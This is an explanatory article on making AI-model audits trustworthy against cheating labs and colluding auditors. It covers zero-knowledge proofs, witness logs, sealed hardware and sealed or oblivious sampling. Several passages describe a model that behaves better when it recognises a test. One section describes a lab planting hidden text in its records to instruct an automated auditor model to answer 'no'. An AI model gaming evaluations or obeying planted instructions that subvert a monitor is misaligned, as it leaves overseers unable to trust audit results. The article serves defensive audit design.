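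The CoSi protocol adds independent witnesses. Before anyone accepts a new log entry, the operator has to send it to the witnesses. Each witness checks that the entry follows from the last one it saw, then signs it. A reader who receives the entry can check the signatures offline.

The number of witnesses determines how many can be corrupt. Suppose there are $N$ witnesses, at most $f$ of them are corrupt, and an entry needs $N - f$ signatures, so that the corrupt ones can't block it by refusing to sign. Two conflicting entries would then share at least $N - 2f$ signers. If that number is greater than $f$, at least one shared signer is honest, and an honest witness never signs two conflicting entries. The log is therefore safe from equivocation when

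$$N - 2f > f, \quad \text{or} \quad N > 3f.$$

With ten witnesses, the log requires seven signatures and tolerates three corrupt witnesses. Syta and colleagues wanted much larger groups, so that even 1,000 colluding witnesses out of more than 3,000 couldn't succeed. Their CoSi protocol merges all the signatures into one of about 100 bytes, and in tests it collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds. AI audits can use the simpler method of attaching signatures one after another, which is practical for tens of witnesses, because a few universities, regulators and rival labs would probably be enough. Rival labs would make good witnesses because they'd have little reason to help a competitor pass.

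Witnesses can't tell whether an entry is true. If the arbiter commits to 60 false scores and shows everyone the same commitments, every witness will sign. The log keeps the arbiter from changing its scores or showing different ones to different people, but someone still has to open the records and check whether the scores are true. The log also shows when the arbiter first committed to a score, which exposes delays.

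### Proving a score in zero knowledge

The inspector needs the model's weights to repeat even ten answers, and the lab would rather not give them to another party. Whoever runs the test can instead publish a zero-knowledge proof that the score is right, which anyone can check without seeing the weights or the prompts.

In the running example, the lab has committed to the weights and the evaluator to the prompts and the answer key. The proof shows that the weights and prompts in the computation match the commitments, that the model's answers come from running those weights on those prompts, and that the number of answers matching the key is the announced total. An arbiter that saw 210 right answers can't produce a valid proof for 270, however much the lab pays it. The arbiter can still hold the secrets and run the test, but nobody has to trust its account of the computation. Rajore and colleagues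 propose that a test's owner use the same kind of proof to show that it ran the test an auditor had checked.

To produce the proof, the prover writes every intermediate number of the computation into a large grid and shows that the numbers obey fixed rules. Suppose one step divides 17 by 5 and rounds down to 3. The prover enters the result, 3, and the remainder, 2. The rule requires that

$$17 = 3 \times 5 + 2$$

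and that the remainder lies between 0 and 4. No other whole-number result satisfies the rule. The software combines all the rules into equations between polynomials, and the prover commits to the grid before it learns at which random points it must show that the equations hold. A grid with a wrong number in it would almost certainly fail, for the same reason that altered inputs fail Arc's check.

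Whoever makes the proof sees both the weights and the prompts. *NanoZK* (2026), a system that proves a language model's computation one layer at a time, hides the weights from outsiders but not the prompt from the company running the model. If the lab makes the proof, it therefore learns all 300 prompts, and the evaluator can't safely use them again. If the arbiter makes the proof, the evaluator doesn't have to trust the arbiter's arithmetic but must still trust it not to reveal the prompts to the lab.

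### From image classifiers to language models

In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) used zero-knowledge proofs to audit both how a company trained a model and what the model did. They argued that a third party acceptable to both sides is hard to find and has to see trade secrets. In their system, ZKAudit, the company commits to each training example, proves every training step using the examples in an order set by a public random source, and publishes a commitment to the final weights. An outsider can afterward ask a question about the data or the weights, and the company publishes the answer with a proof that it computed the answer from the committed versions.

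The models were small image classifiers and a film recommender. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated these costs from cloud computing prices:

| Question | Cost |
|---|---|
| Does the recommender rank a film lower than it should? | $0.42 to $10.59, depending on precision |
| Do any of 1,020 training images resemble a rights holder's work? | $108 |
| How would recommendations change if the inputs were different? | $8,456 |

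The last audit cost the most because the company had to prove the training twice. For the largest image classifier, proving one training step on a single image took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, while checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. This imbalance suits audits because the lab does most of the computation and thousands of people can check the result.

ZKAudit's $108 audit could help the writer who suspects that a lab trained on her books. Dataset inference gives her only statistical evidence, while this proof would cover every item the lab used. But the lab has to cooperate from the start of training, and a similarity check might miss a paraphrase. The audit also reveals the model's architecture. One version depends on public parameters that a group generates in advance, and the group could forge proofs only if every member colluded. More than 75 people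 had contributed to the existing parameters. Another version needs no such group.

Generating proofs for language models has become much faster since then. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proving 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 86 for Gemma 3, a more recent open model from Google. Checking took between 1 and 3.7 seconds. If each of the 300 answers had 1,000 tokens, proving the whole test at Gemma's rate would take about 58 hours. Spreading the work over several machines raised the top speed to 1,855 tokens a minute, which would cut this to less than three hours.

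The evidence for larger models is thinner. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* repeats a figure of 150 seconds per token on one processor core for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The figure comes from a preprint that describes no experimental setup. At that rate, a single core would need more than 500 days for 300,000 tokens. The same page covers Attestable, a start-up that claims to have made such proofs practical and has published early results on a single chip.

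Random sampling reduces the number of proofs needed. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose requiring proofs for only a small fraction of the requests that a company's model answers, to catch companies that secretly substitute a cheaper model. The spot check could work the same way. The arbiter would commit to all 300 records, and the beacon would choose ten that the arbiter must prove. At Gemma's rate, this would take about two hours. If 60 scores were false, the check would have the same 89% chance of catching at least one, without an inspector seeing the weights.

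Proving how a lab trained a large language model is still impractical. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) therefore proves only properties of the finished model, or of a version saved during training, after the lab has committed to it.

*P⁴Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a lab proves that its model's answers are correct, rather than proving the model's computation. The problems are hard to solve but easy to check, such as setting a list of variables to true or false so that a long formula holds. The organisers publish the problems and keep the answers private. Anyone can check the lab's proofs without learning the answers, so nobody has to trust an organiser to mark them. But a person or an ordinary puzzle-solving program could have found the answers, so someone still has to establish that the model did the work. Also, few questions about the safety of an AI model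 have answers that a formula can check.

### A certified model that fails on fresh data

Even a correct proof can certify a bad model. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues trained models that provably scored over 99% on the audit's data but got less than 30% right on fresh data of the same kind. They mainly used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, but preliminary experiments suggest that neural networks have the same problem.

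The lab in this scenario knows the audit data before it commits to a model, so it designs training data that makes the model behave well on those items and badly elsewhere. It then follows the prescribed training procedure and gives a valid proof that the model passes, so the cryptography works as intended. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that wants to reject claims, whose model could pass an audit for accuracy and still turn down valid claims from real customers. Common statistical tests that compare the training data with the audit data didn't reliably detect the manipulation, which sometimes worked even when the lab knew only part of the audit data.

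Luck and colleagues reviewed nine earlier certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, often because they allowed audits on public datasets. A secret dataset gives no protection if a colluding arbiter leaks it early enough for the lab to use it. The lab then gets a false pass, and the proof makes that pass look more trustworthy than a bare signature would.

The repair is to change the order of the steps. The lab commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh test data, and only after that do they produce the proof. Let $t$ be the highest error rate that the auditor wants to accept, $\delta$ a safety margin and $n$ the number of fresh items. The auditor passes a model whose error rate on those items is at most $t + \delta$. Luck and colleagues show that the chance of failing a model with a true error rate of $t$ or less, and the chance of passing one with a true rate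 above $t + 2\delta$, are each at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

With 10,000 items and a margin of 2 percentage points, both chances are below 0.1%. The running example has only 300 prompts, so the margin has to be about 7.8 points to keep both chances below 5%. A model with 90% accuracy would then pass with 247 right answers, and a pass would guarantee a true accuracy of only about 74%, which would still keep out the 70% model.

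The auditor in this analysis may be curious about the lab's secrets but follows the protocol. A colluding auditor could choose the data early and send it to the lab, which would bring back the original problem. In the running example, keeping the prompts from the arbiter for longer can close this gap. The evaluator would write and commit to a pool of, say, 1,000 prompts. After the lab had committed to its model, the beacon would select 300 of them. The evaluator would then give those 300 to the arbiter, who would receive them too late for a leak to help that model.

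If the evaluator reused the prompts, the lab's next model would still benefit. Luck and colleagues conclude that audits are unlikely to be secure if they reuse test data that the lab has largely seen. Writing 300 new prompts for each audit may be practical for simple questions but is much harder for a test like FrontierMath, whose problems only specialists can write. Changing the order also doesn't help when the audit concerns the lab's training data, because the lab chose that data itself and the auditor has nothing to draw.

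A lab can also pass the audit with one model and release another. Luck and colleagues describe certification schemes in which each customer receives a proof that the answer came from the certified model. IMMACULATE's sampling would reduce the computation this requires.

### Hiding which answers count

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and a lab may alter its answers when it knows an auditor is asking. Both problems shrink if neither the model nor the lab can tell which answers the auditor will score.

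deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a "sealed audit" of a system that is already in use. Before the first customer's request arrives, the auditor picks at random which requests it will examine and publishes a commitment to the list. It opens the commitment after the system has answered them all. The system can't treat the audited requests differently, so its failure rate on them is an unbiased estimate of its failure rate for customers. The commitment also prevents the auditor from swapping embarrassing requests for easier ones afterwards.

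In simulations, deVadoss set the highest acceptable failure rate at 5% and examined 400 requests. A system with a true failure rate of 6% passed an ordinary audit in 74% of cases if it recognised every test and failed 60% less often on tests. If it recognised half the tests, it passed in about 9% of cases. In the sealed audit, it passed in 0.2% of cases. These figures come from a mathematical model, not from tests of a real AI system.

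The commitment hides the list from the lab only if the auditor keeps it secret, so a colluding auditor could tell the lab which requests to be careful with. This seems easy to fix. The system's operator could commit to each request and answer as it arrives, and a later beacon number could choose the sample, so that no list would exist while the system was working. Deciding afterwards which answers were failures is harder. As deVadoss acknowledges, the audit is worthless if the company controls those decisions, and the system must not be able to detect that anyone is making them.

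A sealed audit can also check the arbiter. If the arbiter earlier certified that a system fails 2% of the time, the sealed sample provides a measured failure rate to compare with that claim. DeVadoss proposes scoring certifiers this way, using a rule that gives an honest estimate the best expected score.

Godinot and colleagues address labs that alter their answers. They cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, then removed the advertisements those searches would find. Audits that compare how a model treats two groups are especially easy to manipulate. If an auditor sends 400 queries, half from each group, the lab can hide a one-percentage-point difference by changing two answers.

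In their "oblivious" audit, the auditor mixes its 400 queries into a larger set, for example 4,000, and the lab has to answer them all. The lab fixes its answers by sending the auditor a short digest of them. The auditor then collects only the 400 answers it wants, using private information retrieval, a method for fetching a record from a database without revealing which one. In a simple version, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 for the record it wants and a 0 for every other. If the answers are 5, 8 and 3 and the auditor wants the middle one, the lab computes

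$$0 \times 5 + 1 \times 8 + 0 \times 3 = 8$$

without decrypting anything, so it never learns which answer it has sent.

A lab that doesn't know which 400 of the 4,000 queries count has to spread its changes over all of them, so to hide the same one-point difference it would have to change roughly 20 answers instead of two. Godinot and colleagues prove that the number of changed answers rises substantially and argue that this makes the lab easier to catch, provided the auditor already knows the true answers to some of the queries. They also assume that a regulator can force the lab to take part.

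The auditor can defeat the protocol by telling the lab which queries count, as in the sealed audit. An evaluator that distrusts the arbiter can run the oblivious audit directly with the lab, since it needs no third party. But the lab sees all 4,000 queries, so the evaluator can't safely reuse them to test the lab's next model.

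## Replacing the arbiter with sealed hardware

An evaluator could safely reuse its prompts if the lab's model answered them on a machine that the lab couldn't look into. Sealed hardware, also called a secure enclave or a trusted execution environment, should be such a machine. The lab sends in its weights, the evaluator sends in its prompts, and a program that both have approved runs the test, so no organisation has to hold both secrets. Rajore and colleagues measured almost no slowdown with this method. But the parties have to trust whoever makes the chip, hosts the machine and writes the software.

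### How a chip can do the arbiter's job

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) starts from a customer who rents a computer from a cloud provider. The provider could read the customer's data, or run a different program and send back false results. Sealed hardware should prevent both.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the sealed environment starts, the chip also makes a new encryption key, which it uses to encrypt everything in memory and destroys when the environment stops. A cloud employee who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

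To show which software is running, the machine hashes each layer before starting it, from the firmware up to the test program. The chip then signs the list of hashes to produce an attestation. Before sending any secrets, each participant compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It also supplies a random number that the attestation must include, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. The attestation contains a public key created at startup, which lets the participant encrypt its files for that one environment.

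A matching hash is useful only if the participants know what the program does. They need its source code and a way to build exactly the same program from it. If the build is reproducible, every honest person who repeats it gets the same hash, so a single mismatch exposes a swapped program.

In the running example, the audit would go as follows.

1. The lab prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its 300 prompts, the answer key and the marking code.
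2. One of them rents a sealed machine, and both check its attestation.
3. If the two pieces of code have to fit together closely, the parties exchange dummy versions of the model and the test.
4. Each party uploads its code and its encrypted files, then reviews the other's code. The machine runs nothing until both have approved.
5. The program runs the prompts, compares the answers with the key and sends the total, 210, to the recipients that the parties chose beforehand.
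6. The environment shuts down, and the key to its memory disappears.

If everything works, nobody can leak the prompts from the machine or re-score 60 failures. The program can also hash the weights and compare the result with the lab's earlier commitment, which exposes a substitute model. The party that rented the machine can switch it off but has no other special power. It can't secretly repeat the test until the model passes by chance, because a restarted environment has a new key and the evaluator would have to send its prompts again.

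The lab could try to smuggle out information about the prompts through its model's score. The score can take only 301 values, from 0 to 300, so it carries a little over eight bits, about as much as one letter of text.

The review in step 4 is difficult because both sides have trade secrets in their code. Trask and colleagues address this by letting each side hide parts of its code. A program checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying numbers, and that none of these functions can send data over a network. The evaluator can then approve code it can't fully read, provided someone competent has checked the list.

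### The 2024 exercise with public stand-ins

Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined tried the method in 2024, using OpenMined's PySyft software to handle the uploads and approvals. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain that the old open model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential questions, so no real secrets were involved. The sealed machine was in Microsoft's cloud and used an AMD processor and an NVIDIA graphics chip.

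The exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the other 96% of the time agreeing on what to run. The test had five questions and used a model that anyone could download, so a real audit with secret code would presumably take much longer.

Participants found the technical detail tiring and asked for something like the padlock that a browser shows for a secure website. The researcher running the test could see the model's whole architecture, which a lab would usually want to hide. In their account of the exercise, Trask and colleagues also warned that a larger model would need many chips, and that the timing of messages between the chips might reveal something about the model.

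The exercise showed that two organisations could get through the procedure. It couldn't show whether either would trust the procedure with something valuable.

### Testing Gemini in Google's own cloud

In August 2026, Google let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, inside sealed hardware. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI tested it first and the Singapore AI Safety Institute second. The participants call the tests "double-blind" because the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts.

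AVERI took its prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

The machine that protected the secrets and ran the test was in Google Cloud and had an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. AVERI encrypted the prompts before sending them, and only AVERI decrypted the answers. Its staff then scored the answers themselves.

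In their 2026 report, Trask and colleagues published the method but not a score for Gemini or the financial cost. They put the loss of computing speed at less than 5%, based on NVIDIA's earlier measurements rather than on the trial. As in 2024, most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. The model fitted on one graphics chip, but the largest models need a cluster of chips, so the next goal is to seal a whole cluster.

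According to the report, the trial fell short of the design. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's proprietary code stayed in. AVERI knew beforehand that it couldn't inspect all of this code or check it against the approved list, and accepted this. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the machine's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the builds because the builds use private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

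Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says more simply that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." The technical report supports this only if Google's uninspected code and its attestation service behaved as Google described. Nothing suggests that they didn't. Google had little reason to cheat on an unpublished test of a minor model, but a company facing a mandatory audit of its flagship model would have much more reason to cheat.

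All the first-hand accounts of the trial come from organisations that took part in it. Fifteen of the thirty people who signed the technical report list Google as an affiliation. OpenMined names Google as an early funder of PySyft, and thanks AVERI's director and one of the Google researchers for helping to guide the software's development. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but a review by outsiders trying to find flaws would be more convincing.

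### Tying the audit to the model people use

A lab that passes an audit inside sealed hardware can still release a different model. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) deal with this by keeping the model in sealed hardware when the public uses it.

In their protocol, the hardware can first make a compressed copy of the model and attest which original it came from. For the audit, the lab uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads a test that it has agreed with a regulator. The hardware runs the test, then signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes it in a public log.

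When a member of the public later opens a session, a new sealed environment reads that statement and loads the lab's model. If the model's hash doesn't match, the environment stops. Otherwise it answers the user's prompt and attaches an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. If the answer is dangerous, the user can take it to the regulator as evidence that the audited model produced it.

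In the running example, the lab couldn't pass the audit with a strong substitute and then serve the 70% model under the substitute's certificate. But it would need a new audit whenever it changed the model's weights, which labs do often.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on Amazon's sealed hardware, which had no graphics chip. They sent the model 500 prompts from each of three standard tests.

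| | Sealed hardware | Ordinary graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The cost per token was about 48 times higher than on an unsealed graphics chip. Using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip raised the cost by a factor of 21.7, the paper's headline figure, and sealing the processor then roughly doubled it. At these rates, 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 45 hours and cost $17, which is negligible for an important audit. Serving millions of users this way would be far too slow, but Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with sealed graphics chips to cut the extra cost to as little as a factor of five.

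The drop in accuracy matters more. The prototype had to use a compressed model with a shorter context, while the ordinary chip ran the full version. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a lab could audit the compressed model as a valid approximation of the original, then release the original. The 7.5-point gap is too large for this approximation if the model scores near the pass mark.

The protocol also lets the parties repeat an audit on several makers' hardware, which makes a false result less likely but increases the risk of a leak. Suppose there are three kinds of chip, and each has an independent 5% chance of being broken. If all three must report the same result, a false one gets through only when all three are broken, a chance of about 1 in 8,000. But every chip holds the prompts and the weights, so one broken chip is enough for a leak, and the risk rises from 5% with one kind of chip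 to 14% with three.

### Whom the parties still have to trust

Sealed hardware relies on its own non-collusion assumption. Trask and colleagues state in the 2026 report that the guarantees hold unless the cloud provider and the chip maker conspire against the customer. In the Gemini trial, the cloud provider was also the company under audit.

| Who | What they could do for a dishonest lab | In AVERI's test of Gemini |
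|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Certify a false chip or leak its secret keys | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Cloud operator | Tamper with the machine or switch it off | Google |
| Attestation service | Approve a machine that runs the wrong software | Google |
| Makers of the operating system | Leave a way out for the data | Google |
| Makers of the audit software | Leave a way out for the data, or let unapproved code run | OpenMined |
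| Makers of the model's software | Copy the prompts with code that nobody inspected | Google |
| Reviewers of the code | Approve a program that leaks or miscounts | AVERI |

Google appears four times, and moving the test to another company's cloud would remove at least two of those entries. This is possible, since the 2024 exercise ran in Microsoft's cloud. The lab would have to let its encrypted weights leave its buildings, and the host would need to have no stake in the lab. This seems reasonable to ask for in a high-stakes audit.

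The chip maker is probably harder to corrupt than an ordinary arbiter. A small audit firm may depend on one lab for a large share of its income, whereas a chip maker sells to companies all over the world. If customers learned that it had helped a lab cheat, it could lose far more than the lab would pay. But the lab may need to corrupt only one employee with access to the right keys, as KPMG needed only a few people at its regulator. And if the keys leak, every audit that relies on that type of chip becomes doubtful.

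The reviewers are the easiest to overlook. An evaluator without the skill to read the lab's code may hire an expert to approve it. If that expert colludes with the lab, he can approve a program that outputs 270 whatever the model answers, and the attestation will correctly confirm that the approved program ran. The expert then has the same power over the result as the arbiter had, with less work to do.

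Sealed hardware protects the lab and the auditor from each other, but when the auditor approves the code, the hardware doesn't protect the public from a secret agreement between them. Publishing the test program and its hash would help, because outsiders could look for a faulty count in the program without seeing the prompts or the weights.

### Flaws in the hardware and in how companies use it

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from sealed hardware or interfere with it, and some attacks require physical access to the machine. Chip makers respond with updates, and an attestation can show which version a chip is running, so a participant can refuse to use a chip that is out of date. Updates protect less against someone who controls the building where the machine is kept, which is another reason not to let a lab host its own audit.

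Many weaknesses come from the software around the chip. WhatsApp built a service that summarises users' messages inside sealed hardware so that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, can't read them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in the service before launch, eight of them serious. In some cases, data that the attestation didn't cover could change how the software behaved, so a user's phone would have accepted a compromised machine as genuine. Another flaw would have let an attacker reuse an old attestation.

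Before the launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why in each case. Trail of Bits concluded that the approach can work but that other companies are likely to make the same subtle mistakes. It also found that outsiders still had trouble reproducing the software exactly, the same difficulty that Trask and colleagues reported for Google's operating system.

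These findings mean a valid attestation in an AI audit is good evidence only if someone independent has examined the whole installation. The examination takes weeks of skilled work that few evaluators could do themselves.

### Putting an automated auditor inside

Besides counting right answers, the program inside the sealed hardware could use a language model to read a lab's private records and answer a question about them. Both sides would choose a model that anyone can download, agree on its instructions word for word and sign them. The hardware would release only the answer.

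Sealed hardware could help with leaked prompts, which commitments and zero-knowledge proofs don't detect. The evaluator would supply its 300 prompts and the lab its training data, and a model running on the hardware would look for copies or paraphrases. If the hardware can release only "yes" or "no", at most one bit escapes, even if the model misbehaves. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes a similar protocol, Agentic Witnessing, in which a model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

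A language model will sometimes wrongly flag a lab, so the lab needs a way to appeal. It could submit further evidence to the same sealed model, under instructions that both sides had signed. A dishonest lab could abuse this by trying one excuse after another until one changed the model's verdict, but a public count of failed appeals would reveal the repeated attempts.

Deception by the lab is a bigger problem. The lab could hide text in its records that tells the model to answer "no", and since it has its own copy of the model, it could test different versions of the text until one worked. Keeping the model secret from the lab would make this harder, but then the lab would have to trust whoever made the model.

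The lab also chooses which records to submit and could leave out the incriminating files. To prevent this, human evaluators would have to visit the lab regularly and check that the sealed machine receives the real data. An automated auditor therefore suits narrow questions asked every week, with people occasionally checking that the questions and data are still the right ones.

### Three computers that check one another

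An automated auditor would still depend on the chip maker. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants to avoid this dependence. His working paper is about treaties between rival states such as the United States and China, neither of which would trust a chip from the other's suppliers. Chip makers can make malicious changes that are very hard to detect even with an electron microscope, and commercial firms may be unable to resist their own governments.

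His design uses ordinary computers and has them check one another. Small devices record the traffic that enters and leaves an AI data centre and send the inspectors only hashes of it. The inspectors pick some of these hashes at random, and the side under inspection must then feed the matching data into a guarded room in the same building. The room's only connections to the outside are a few controlled cables.

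The room holds at least three computers from different suppliers. The inspected side trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the third. Each computer repeats the recorded computation and reaches a verdict, and a result leaves the room only if all the computers agree. Both sides also see everything that goes out, so neither side's computer can add a message unnoticed.

The two sides don't have to trust any of the same digital parts, but they do have to agree on some simple optical parts, such as splitters that copy a light signal from one glass fibre into two and devices that let light pass in only one direction. Inspectors can examine these under a microscope or take them to a laboratory.

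In the running example, the lab's computer might report 270 right answers while the other two report 210. Nothing would leave the room, and the disagreement would start an investigation. The lab could block a result with its own computer alone, but it would have to corrupt both of the others in the same way to get a false pass. A dishonest computer can also reveal one bit each time by disagreeing on purpose. The parties therefore have to decide in advance how many faults they will tolerate.

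Inspectors need to check only a small sample of the records. If they repeat 300 randomly chosen computations and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the records are false. As with Verde, the repeated computations must give exactly the same results as the originals, so the inspected side has to log details such as how many requests its chips processed together.

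The design is still a draft, and some of its parts have never been built. Cankaya thinks it should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It also relies heavily on guards, cameras and inspections, which are normal in arms control but would be excessive for a yearly test of a chatbot. For most audits, sealed hardware in a neutral company's cloud looks like the better choice. Repeating the computation on separately sourced computers makes sense when the chip maker's government might want the lab to pass.

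### Decisions the hardware can't make

Sealed hardware works best when every question can be marked against an answer key. In AVERI's test, people had to decide whether each of Gemini's answers was harmful, and nobody outside AVERI can check those decisions without seeing the answers. A colluding marker could re-score 60 answers after they had left the machine. AVERI could have had the program commit to every answer before releasing it, and an inspector could then have re-marked a random sample.

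A dispute is also harder to settle after the environment has erased its memory. If the lab complains about an unfair prompt, the evaluator has to show the prompt and the model's answer to someone who can decide whether the complaint is justified. Cankaya leaves the same problem open. His computers can detect that two results differ, but the parties need an agreed procedure for deciding whether fraud or a technical fault caused the difference.

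The hardware protects prompts only once they enter it. MLCommons bought AILuminate's prompts from data providers under strict confidentiality agreements, but anyone who handled them could have leaked them earlier. Feedback to the lab after the test can also reveal the evaluator's methods. According to MINT Research, AVERI's confidential report gave Google written observations as well as some numbers.

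Sealed hardware also cannot ensure that the public learns the result. A program can send its verdict straight to a public log, as in Attestable Audits, so that neither side can suppress or soften it. But both sides have to approve that program first, and a lab that expects to fail can refuse unless a law requires it to accept. Google had no such obligation, and the hardware would have kept AVERI's findings just as private if Gemini had given a harmful answer to every prompt.
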